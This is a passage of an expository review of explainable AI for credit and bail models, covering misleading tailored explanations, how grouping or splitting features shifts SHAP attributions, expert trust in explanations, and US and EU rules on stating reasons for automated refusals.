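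Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested how much race helps to predict a recidivism score. They subtracted their estimate of the part of the score that depends on age, then trained four kinds of model to predict the rest, with and without race. For the most accurate kind, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. So each model that used race had a counterpart that fitted almost as well without it.

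This does not rule out that COMPAS depends on race. Race improved the fit slightly in every comparison, and the researchers lacked most of the 137 questionnaire answers that go into the scores. One question asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, which could bring in race indirectly. Rudin and colleagues also had to guess the form of the age effect and could not check their guess against the secret formula. Their comparison does show that ProPublica's good fit was not evidence that COMPAS used race, just as the tailored explanation's good fit was not evidence that the bail model ignored it. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The tailored explanation fits that label, since it matched 98.2 percent of the bail model's predictions.

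### Letting people ask about race

Lakkaraju and Bastani set aside six of the 47 students for a follow-up and let them question the software. If a student asked how the model treats defendants of different races or genders, for example, the software returned an explanation that first divided defendants by race or gender and then listed separate rules for each group. One of the six (16.7 percent) trusted the model, close to the 9.1 percent among students who had read the model's actual rules.

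Six people are too few to settle much. Unlike ordinary users, they had also already filled in a survey about which features a bail model should avoid, so they had good reason to ask about race. A clinician who has never heard of the blank smoking field in the earlier diabetes example would not think to ask about it. Asking about race also helps only if the developer has left it in the software's list of possible conditions.

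The paper's proof also works in reverse. If the model uses the wanted feature and the explanation uses the unwanted one, the two still agree perfectly. An explanation that divides defendants by race could therefore show different rules for each group even if the model never used race, as may have happened with COMPAS. In the follow-up, the students' distrust was justified because the researchers had built race into the model. A user of an unknown model would have grounds for suspicion, but someone would have to test the model on inputs in which the correlated features do not vary together to find out which ones it uses.

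### Feature names as a test of fairness

The law students seem to have judged the model by whether the words "race" and "gender" appeared in its explanation. Their reaction fits *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), an experiment with charts explaining biased models. Whether participants perceived bias predicted how much they trusted a model, and their understanding of the charts had no separate effect. Participants also trusted a model more when they expected it to give them a loan.

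Checking an explanation for feature names such as "gender" fails when a model discriminates through a feature whose name seems harmless. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people, who judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers added an invented gender to each real loan record so that women repaid less often. One version of the model used gender, while another used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In the cases people saw, both versions predicted repayment for 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men.

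Participants were significantly more likely to call the model unfair when the explanation listed gender, but not when it listed the university, even though it correctly showed how the model used that feature. With either explanation, participants approved fewer women and followed the model more closely than people who saw only the predictions. This was true even of those who saw gender listed and rated the model as less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the predictions.

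In the university version, the remedy that worked was telling people facts that a list of features doesn't contain. Participants who saw explanations recognised the unfairness and approved more women after learning that the model favoured men and that certain colleges were associated with women. Without explanations, the same disclosures made people more aware of the unfairness but didn't significantly change their decisions.

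Restoring race and gender to the explanation would have warned the students in the bail study, but only because the model used those features directly. If it had relied on housing and education as stand-ins for race, a completely faithful explanation might have reassured them as much as the tailored one did.

### Experts looked for what they already knew

The bail participants were chosen for their legal knowledge, which might have been expected to protect them. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared experts with laypeople by asking 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine advising an organisation on whether to adopt image-recognition models. The models were fictional, and participants were told that each was 97 percent accurate.

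Each explanation consisted of a highlighted area of the image and a faithfulness score. The highlighted area either covered the part an expert would look at or missed it. The score, set very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05), represented the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation gave about the same output as the model. Participants saw all four combinations in each task and rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

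The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which made the students the experts in that task. They taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species. They taught neither group to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, a task in which the doctors were already the experts. The table shows how much each part of the explanation changed the average rating in the two tasks that had both experts and laypeople. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

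| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sex: students (experts) | Butterfly sex: doctors (laypeople) | X-rays: doctors (experts) | X-rays: students (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right area instead of wrong, high score | 1.50* | −0.10 | 1.81* | 0.23 |
| Right area instead of wrong, low score | 1.05* | 0.25 | 1.11* | 0.00 |
| High score instead of low, right area | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
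| High score instead of low, wrong area | 0.05 | 0.80* | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Experts responded strongly to the highlighted area in every comparison, including in the task where everyone had been taught. The score had no significant effect on them. One doctor wrote that seeing the right area was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the score.

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weaker. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and in the X-ray task neither part of the explanation had much effect on the students. The significance test was strict because it corrected for 36 comparisons. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and the asterisks marking significant results match 0.0014.

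Some of the experts' behaviour was reasonable. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the model is probably using the wrong evidence and a doctor should reject it. The troubling result is in the second row of the table, where the score is near 0.05. At that score, the highlighted area gives almost no information about the model, so its position should hardly matter. Yet doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher, on a scale with a range of 4, when the highlight fell where they would have looked themselves.

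Teaching experts to check the score first would help with explanations like these, but it would not have helped the law students, because the score measures how often an explanation's predictions match the model's. The tailored bail explanation would have passed with a score of 98.2 percent, and it showed the features the students wanted to see.

### The same edit with good intentions

Lakkaraju and Bastani meant to mislead, unlike most people who edit explanations, but well-meant designs use similar steps. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked people who knew the subject which features were relevant, kept the unwelcome ones out and favoured the welcome ones. The diabetes specialist who marked clinically meaningful values took the first two steps, and the searches that favour familiar features do something close to the third. A bank could take all three because its staff found race upsetting to read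 about, or because it wanted customers to see only reasons they would understand, and readers would get the same explanation as if the bank had meant to deceive them.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested manipulated explanations for both harmful and helpful purposes. They first learned how people's decisions respond to feature attributions, then calculated attributions that would push people toward a chosen answer. The calculation started from random numbers and used nothing from the AI model except its prediction, which the new attributions still had to support. People's decisions became significantly less fair on three of four tasks, including predicting reoffending, when the aim was unfair decisions, and significantly more accurate on three of the four when the aim was correct ones.

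In both cases, people did not rate the altered explanations as significantly less transparent or useful than genuine ones from SHAP or LIME. Each participant saw only one kind and so could not compare them, but most people who receive an explanation in practice can't either. The film-review experiments left it unclear whether better decisions depended on learning anything about the model. In Li and Yin's experiments, the gains in accuracy did not depend on this, because the attributions contained almost no information about how the model worked.

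Searching for a new set of rules can mislead by introducing features that the model never used, whereas reweighting a list leaves those features at zero. The bail software searched for rules, and the tailored explanation that students read listed missed court dates as a factor, although they had no effect on any prediction.

Lakkaraju and Bastani had put race into the model themselves, but a well-meaning designer may not know there is anything to hide. If the designer excludes race from the explanation of an unfamiliar model, the exclusion might be harmless because the model never used race. How often the explanation agrees with the model is little help in telling whether it did. In the bail study, the explanation that could use all four features agreed with the model on 98.9 percent of cases. Banning race and gender lowered agreement by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of the roughly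 8,000 defendants in the test set. A designer could easily accept that loss for an explanation that people would rather read.

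## Grouping ages and races before the explanation is computed

Lakkaraju and Bastani hid race by keeping it out of the explanation. A designer can also leave a feature in and make it look unimportant by grouping its values before running SHAP, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands or merging several racial categories into one. Developers do this routinely, often for reasons unrelated to explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that it can move age or race well down the list of features ranked by importance.

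### Why a wide band lowers an attribution

Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender whose model wrongly denies a loan to Ann, who is 30. With exact ages, SHAP gives her age a large attribution because 30 is unusually young among the lender's applicants. The lender fears a lawsuit, so it sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before running SHAP again on the same model. Most applicants are below 50, so Ann's age now looks typical and its attribution shrinks.

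To see how the attribution shrinks, suppose each year of age adds 0.01 to the model's approval score, and the baseline is the average over the four applicants in the example. The model still needs a number for age, so the lender replaces each age with the median of its band.

| Applicant | Exact age | Attribution of exact age | Age after banding | Attribution after banding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
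| Ann | 30 | −0.10 | 40 | −0.025 |
| Bob | 40 | 0 | 40 | −0.025 |
| Cat | 50 | +0.10 | 50 | +0.075 |
| Dan | 40 | 0 | 40 | −0.025 |

Banding cuts the attribution for Ann's age to a quarter, as a relevance weight of 0.25 would. But a weight changes every applicant's attribution by the same factor, whereas banding raises Bob's from zero to the same value as Ann's, because the bands make the two applicants indistinguishable.

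Banding is also harder to detect than weighting. A checker can compare a weighted list with the raw explanation, but with banding the raw explanation already contains the edit. Its attributions add up correctly, but to the score Ann would get if she were 40. For example, her actual score might be 0.35 and her score at 40 might be 0.45. If the lender approves applicants at 0.50, both scores mean refusal, so a checker who compares only the decisions will miss the difference between the scores.

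### Fixed models and retrained models

Hwang and colleagues used 2018 census survey data from Virginia for two tasks. One was to predict from eight features whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000. The other was to predict from 16 features whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance. For both they used gradient-boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

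For one person in the income data, dividing age into 12 equally wide bands while keeping the model fixed moved age from first place to fifth. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the change. The chart's caption gives age an attribution of 0.99 before banding and 0.37 after, but the text gives −0.59 before banding. The text also describes the fall as five places, when it is four. The text and caption agree on the two ranks, so the ranks are more reliable than the attributions, but they describe only one person.

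The largest shifts came from experiments that trained a new model for each grouping. In these experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. The ranking must have counted each category of a feature such as race as a separate entry, because no feature can move 20 places in a list of eight.

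These experiments are weak evidence that explanations mislead. A model trained on age bands receives the same age input for a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old in the same band, so if age influences the model's output less, a lower attribution to age is correct.

Hwang and colleagues also retrained the income model with race reduced to two categories, one racial group and all others. The average attribution of race fell in every version. When the model could distinguish only Asian people from everyone else, race was the most important feature for far fewer people, but its average attribution among them was higher than among those for whom race was most important under the original categories.

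For the health-insurance task, Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another. This brought the attribution of race close to zero, probably for the same reason as with Ann's age. White and Black people make up most of Virginia's population, so belonging to the merged category barely distinguishes anyone from the baseline. For 98 percent of people, the attributions still added up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction, so someone who checked only the outcomes would have found little wrong.

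It is less clear that the model stayed fixed in this experiment. Hwang and colleagues say in the set-up that it did, but they later say that the model always trains on the transformed feature, and in the introduction they list the near-zero result among the retraining experiments. If they did retrain it, the low attribution would accurately describe a model that could not tell White people from Black people. They also show that someone can choose the groups in order to hide a feature's influence.

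### Separating the effect of banding from noise

A change in the ranking does not prove that grouping caused it, because SHAP can give different results each time it runs. To calculate what the model predicts when a feature is unknown, SHAP fills in values from a sample of other people, called the background. Most versions also try only a sample of the possible feature combinations.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting variation by running SHAP repeatedly on the same predictions by the same neural network. On income data from Virginia, the top three features differed between runs by more than a baseline for random variation in 24 percent of comparisons. On a credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons. The boosted models in the 2025 experiments may have given steadier results, but those experiments did not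 compare repeated runs.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 from 1994 US census data. Patel then froze the model and confirmed at the end that no tree had changed. The experiment divided age into three, five or ten bands, either equally wide or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Each time, Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain the model's predictions for the same 120 people. To measure noise, Patel also ran both methods several times on the exact ages.

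| Result | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Groupings in which age's attribution typically changed by more than the noise | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical change as a multiple of the noise | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Lowest median rank correlation between lists before and after banding | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| Median rank correlation between two runs on exact ages | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| People for whom age changed place, with three equally wide bands | 80% | 62% |

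Without the noise measurement, LIME's small changes would have looked like effects of banding in all six groupings. In four of them, a user comparing two single runs could not have told the effect from noise.

Patel also found that banding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 percent of people. A standard measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell only from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. But between 45 and 94 percent of people, depending on the grouping, kept the same predicted class while the SHAP attribution for their age changed more than it had in almost any rerun. A developer who checked only the model's predictions would therefore have missed most of the changes to its explanations.

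Freezing the model does not fully isolate the effect on the explanation, because the model still receives different ages. Patel proves this for SHAP. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the person, $B$ the background and $q$ the step that replaces an age with its band's midpoint. Then

$$\text{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{SHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B))$$

The left side is the explanation of the model with the banding step in front of it, and the right side is the explanation of the unchanged model for a person of the midpoint age, compared with people whose ages are also midpoints. So Ann's banded explanation is a correct explanation of the unchanged model for someone else, whose age is the midpoint of Ann's band.

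LIME's smaller response is not a good reason to prefer it. Any change in the gap between the prediction and the baseline must appear somewhere in SHAP's list, but the constant term in LIME's linear formula can absorb it. LIME's greater noise may also hide an effect of similar size. LIME's standard software also sorts every continuous feature into four bands by default. Patel turned this setting off, but a bank that left it on would get explanations based on bands even if nobody had decided to use them.

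### How far the two results conflict

Both papers find that banding can change the attribution of age while the model stays fixed. Much of their apparent disagreement about rankings comes from what they measured. The 20-place shifts came from retrained models and a list that counted categories separately. Patel ranked 12 whole features, so none could move more than 11 places. When Patel trained a second forest on banded ages, the typical change in SHAP's attribution of age was about twice as large as with the frozen model and the same number of bands. Retraining may therefore explain part of the larger shifts.

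Patel's statement that the top of the ranking "never moves" is too strong. It rests on a median overlap of 100 percent between the top three features before and after banding, which means only that they stayed the same in at least half of the comparisons. The rank correlation is also insensitive to a large move by one feature. For 12 features it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{12\,(12^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves. If age falls from first to fifth and the four features behind it each move up one place, the squared moves sum to 20 and the correlation is still 0.93. A fall like the one in the 2025 example would therefore hardly register. The lowest median in Patel's results, 0.979, corresponds to a sum of 6, as when one feature drops two places and two others each move up one. The typical list barely changed, but a few people could still have seen age fall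 a long way.

Patel's evidence covers one feature, one dataset and one kind of model, and does not include merged racial categories. It suggests that banding often won't mislead a reader who wants only the names of the top few features, but is more likely to mislead one who uses the numbers to judge how much age mattered. If a designer wants people to see "under 50" instead of an exact age, the software can calculate the attribution from the exact age and use the band only as a label.

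### One feature split into many columns

Splitting a feature can hide its influence as effectively as merging its values. Many models accept only numbers, so developers often split race into yes-or-no columns, one for each category. SHAP then computes a separate attribution for each column. If a biased model refuses a Black applicant, part of the effect of race may appear under "Black = yes" and part under "White = no".

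Suppose "White: no" adds 0.05 to the applicant's estimated risk, "Black: yes" adds 0.04, "Asian: no" adds 0.02 and "Other: no" adds 0.01. If missed payments add 0.09, they come first on the list, even though race adds 0.12 in total. A display threshold could also remove the smaller race columns.

As with the shopping indicators in the loan example, the remedy is to add up the columns' contributions before ranking. Hwang and colleagues did this in 2025 to estimate the total effect of race. The sum must keep each contribution's sign. If "Asian: no" had lowered the risk by 0.02, race would have added 0.08 in total, and missed payments would rightly have come first. The same applies to age if a developer gives each age band its own column.

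As in the earlier example of three multiplied features, the sum of the columns' attributions can differ from the attribution that race would get as a single feature. Splitting race can also make SHAP run the model on impossible people, such as someone in two exclusive categories at once. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, compared the two calculations for 5,000 people in census data, using marital status, type of employer, race and education. The order of the features differed in 10 percent of cases. Over the whole group, education looked important when they added up its columns but unimportant when they treated them as one feature.

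Software can avoid the problem by treating race as one feature while it computes the explanation and converting it to columns only when it passes a case to the model. Patel's experiment worked this way, as did the 2026 study of repeated SHAP runs. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) discusses another solution, the Owen value, which is a variant of the Shapley value for features that belong in groups. It uses only orders that reveal a group's members one after another, so the attributions of the race columns add up exactly to what race would get as a single feature. If a bank has only ordinary column attributions, adding them up is still better than ranking the columns separately. In the census comparison by Amoukou and colleagues, the sums ranked the features in the same order as the joint calculation in 90 percent of cases.

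## Credit refusals and the rule against leaving out a principal reason

An American lender cannot freely choose which reasons it gives for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and explains them in an official interpretation. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them.

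### Which edits the rule forbids

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". For decisions based on a scoring model, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

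The rule forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason because it seems irrelevant. In the loan example, postcode had the largest effect on the score, so a refusal notice without it would break the rule, even though the credit officer thought it a weak predictor. Lenders also can't leave out a principal reason because the applicant can't change it. The Act lets some scoring systems use age, and if age was the main reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose it. The SHAP variant that sets the attributions of unchangeable features to zero would leave age out.

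A lender also must not give reasons that the model never used, as happened in the tailored explanation of the bail model. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors.

The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A lender can stop after the four largest, as long as it has not left out a principal reason. But as Barocas and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason.

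In the loan example, if the bank lists the four largest features separately, the applicant sees postcode, missed payments, debt ratio and income, with a displayed share of 79 percent. Each of the six shopping indicators has a share of only 3.6 percent, so none looks like a principal reason. As a group, however, they tie for second place, and a list of postcode, missed payments, shopping habits and debt ratio has a displayed share of 93 percent. The interpretation does not settle whether a "factor" is one feature or a group of related ones, so a bank could argue that the list without shopping habits complies.

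### The rule after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on algorithms, but the duty to give reasons remains. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed whether lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample forms in Regulation B, which offer ready-made reasons such as "length of employment". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

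In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau said it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden on companies. It described guidance as generally non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, observes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the notice withdrew 67 documents without disputing the content of any. Regulation B and its official interpretation were not among the documents withdrawn.

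The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule scheduled for publication on April 22, 2026, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, added conditions for credit programs aimed at disadvantaged groups, and removed liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects. It took effect 90 days after publication. The regulation's official interpretation still bans leaving out a principal reason.

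These changes may still make the reasons less useful to applicants. Under the new rule, someone who learns that postcode was the main reason for a refusal can no longer prove a violation of this Act by showing that postcode affects racial groups unequally. The Bureau also announced in 2025 that it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires, although state authorities and other federal agencies keep their powers.

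### Two accepted comparisons

The interpretation describes two ways to select reasons and allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

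The raw attributions in the loan example already use the average for all applicants. Suppose applicants who barely pass have an average risk of 0.39, just under the bank's cut-off of 0.40, and that many of them live in postcodes the model also treats as risky.

| Factor | Risk added for the refused applicant | Average risk added for those who barely pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
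| Missed payments | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Shopping habits | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Debt ratio | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Income | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Postcode is now third instead of first. A bank that didn't want postcode at the top could move it down by choosing this comparison, without applying any weights. Postcode would still appear on a list of four reasons, but not on a list of two. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether firms use either of the two methods, which date from 1985.

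### The method from Wells Fargo

Both official methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true when a model's features interact. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a solution developed at the American bank Wells Fargo. They compare the refused applicant with an approved one, real or constructed, and divide the difference between the two predictions among the features.

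For a model $f$ with two features, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the declined applicant's values and $A_1$ and $A_2$ those of the approved reference. The first feature's contribution is

$$E_1=\tfrac12\bigl\{[f(D_1,D_2)-f(A_1,D_2)]+[f(D_1,A_2)-f(A_1,A_2)]\bigr\}$$

Each square bracket holds the effect of swapping the first feature. The second feature has the declined applicant's value in the first bracket and the reference's value in the second. Suppose high debt alone raises the output by 1, many recent credit applications alone raise it by 1, and the two together raise it by 3. Debt then adds 2 when the many credit applications are already present and 1 when they are not, so its contribution is the average, 1.5. The contribution of credit applications is the same. With more features, the method averages over every order of swapping, which gives Shapley values measured from the prediction for one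 approved applicant instead of the average prediction. The number of model runs doubles with each added feature, so 20 features need about a million.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit card applications with ten features. They measured risk in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, and refused anyone whose chance of default exceeded 25 percent. The table shows how they explained the refusal of one applicant, who had an 86 percent chance of default.

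| Group of features | Share of the gap, features treated separately | Share of the gap, each group treated as one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue debts (three features) | 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% | 75.7% |
| Credit age (one feature) | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances (two features) | 0.5% and −3.4% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit (two features) | 0.0% and −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Credit inquiries (two features) | 0% and 0% | 0% |

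If a lender listed the four features with the largest shares separately, three of the four reasons would describe overdue debts. After grouping, two reasons cover everything that substantially raised the risk. For another applicant, repeated reasons could push a different one off the list. Grouping also changed the share of credit age, which was ungrouped, because the calculation no longer included combinations in which only some of the related features were swapped.

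The choice of reference deserves more caution. Nair and colleagues set each feature of their reference applicant at the 75th percentile, which gave a 1.6 percent chance of default. A second refused applicant had a 29.4 percent chance and missed the cut-off by 4.4 percentage points. In log odds, this applicant was 3.24 from the reference but only 0.22 from the cut-off. The resulting reasons, mainly credit age and the number of credit inquiries, therefore describe the applicant's differences from a very safe customer more than the changes that would have reversed the decision. Nair and colleagues chose this reference only for illustration. It matches neither of the CFPB's two comparisons, so a lender that adopted it would need to check that it gave similar enough results.

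They also used domain knowledge to change the model instead of its explanation. For six of the ten features, experts specified whether a higher value should raise or lower risk, and the researchers trained a neural network that had to follow those directions. It scored 0.797 on new cases, slightly better than an unconstrained network's 0.787, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How the reference changes the leading reason

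Sudjianto and Burakov used a simulation to measure how often the choice of reference changes the leading reason for a refusal. They divided credit records into six groups, such as delinquency and revolving credit, and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated datasets. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant according to the model's decision trees. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32 percent of refused applicants.

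Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the model with the formula that had generated the defaults and kept the same references, the leading reason changed for about 7 percent. Both kinds of reference consist of people who barely passed, so a lender could plausibly defend either under the official interpretation.

The earlier applicant, who had a serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available credit, shows how large the change can be. These are the contributions to the score gap in log odds, where positive numbers count against the applicant.

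| Group | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The random references also used 53 percent of their credit on average, so revolving credit did not count against the applicant. All the similar references had a delinquency, but they used only 27 percent of their credit. A notice based on the random references would not mention revolving credit, while one based on the similar references would list it first. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

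Grouping features also means that someone has to choose the stated reason after the calculation. Sudjianto and Burakov keep balance, credit limit and utilization together because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so swapping one alone would create an impossible record. But a large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the lender should write "balance too high", "limit too low" or "utilization too high", and whoever chooses may prefer the most familiar or least embarrassing version.

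The CFPB does not require the lender to state a direction, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant in the table had held credit for more than 24 years, but the age of the credit file was still the second-largest reason with random references. This happened because the simulation was designed to make short histories less risky for people who used much of their credit. A notice that said only "length of credit history" would probably lead this applicant to guess wrongly that the history was too short.

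### Features an applicant can usefully change

Even a correct list of principal reasons may give an applicant no way to win approval. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness instead. A feature's responsiveness score is the fraction of permitted changes to it that would win approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record and $A_j(x)$ is the set of possible changes to feature $j$, including any changes they cause in other features. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could reduce the number of loans to two, one or zero, and two of these three changes would lead to approval, so the number of loans scores two thirds. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

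Cheon and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of listing the four features with the highest SHAP scores. The table gives their results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | Could win approval by changing one feature | Only by changing several | No possible change would work | SHAP list includes at least one responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
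| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% |

On the German data, about three quarters of refused applicants could have been approved by changing one feature, but no SHAP list included such a feature. The lists are poor advice for applicants, but this is not an error in SHAP, which measures what moved the prediction.

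A list based on responsiveness scores leaves out any feature that scores zero. For home-equity credit, the lists averaged 2.3 features and went to only 41 percent of refused applicants. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whom no change could help and alerting developers or regulators instead. An American lender could not substitute such alerts for reasons, because the 59 percent of refused applicants who got no list have the same right to reasons as the others.

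Even when a feature is responsive, changing it in the direction people would expect may not help an applicant. In a test with more detailed data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 percent of available credit whom the model would approve at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could win approval by changing income only if it fell by at least $581. The directional constraints that Nair and colleagues built into their network would prevent such results if a lender applied them to those features. In Cheon and colleagues' test, only 6 percent of SHAP lists included a feature that would reliably help once changed far enough in the expected direction, compared with about 32 percent of lists based on responsiveness.

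### Assumptions behind the advice

Responsiveness scores depend on what the lender assumes an applicant can do, and an explanation that lists only the features to change can hide others that need to stay the same. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone told to earn more. Finding a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, so if the model uses both features, the applicant can follow the advice and be refused again.

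To advise applicants on what to change, a lender also needs a common scale for comparing different changes. Based on its data, one lender might treat an extra $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year of employment, while another might use $10,000. The two lenders could then recommend different changes, and neither scale would show which was easier for a particular person. To find that out, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, so applicants may have to give up some privacy to get more helpful advice. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time the applicant returns, so the advice may no longer apply.

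These choices give the lender considerable discretion. For example, many lenders set an interest rate as well as approving or refusing the loan, so a counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan when different changes would qualify them for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender could base its advice on whichever rate is most profitable. Principal reasons give the lender less opportunity to do this because they describe a decision it has already made, but as the simulations showed, the choice of reference can still change which reason comes first.

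Congress seems to have wanted the notice to tell applicants both what counted against them and what they might improve. The legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote describes applicants learning "where and how their credit status is deficient", which covers both. The notice requirement is also part of a law against discrimination, and for that purpose a factor the applicant cannot change may be the most important one to disclose.

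### Would two labelled lists work?

A lender could use separate lists to explain a refusal and to show what might change it. In the loan example, the first list, headed "Why we refused your application", would rank postcode, missed payments, shopping habits and debt ratio by their raw attributions. The second, headed "What could change the result", would come from testing changes on the model. The lender could shorten or reorder the second list to suit the applicant without hiding anything about the refusal.

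Testing how changes to an applicant's data affect the predicted risk would also catch bad advice. An applicant following the weighted list would work on missed payments, debt ratio and income. But bringing all three to average levels would lower the risk only from 0.62 to 0.44, and the bank would still refuse the loan. Bringing shopping habits to average instead of income would lower it to 0.38, which is enough for approval. If the bank did not want to advise customers to shop elsewhere, it might reconsider using shopping habits in the model.

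American refusal notices already combine two similar lists, the reasons for the refusal and the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. According to the CFPB, disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, because the score and the decision are different things. The sample forms have room for both lists.

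Headings alone may not prevent confusion, because seeing several explanations together did not reliably correct people's mistakes in the credit interviews described earlier. A lender could test a draft notice by asking readers which factor counted most against the applicant and, separately, which change would help. Lenders may also resist giving more detail, since Barocas and colleagues note that enough explanations would eventually reveal the model. Two lists still seem better than one list serving both purposes, because the first can meet the legal duty without compromise.

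### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, concerned a customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

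Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. Even if the statement was true, equally weighted features can affect a score by different amounts, because a feature's contribution also depends on how far the person's value is from the average. CK could not tell from the statement whether her age, her address or something else had lowered her score.

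According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025, that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

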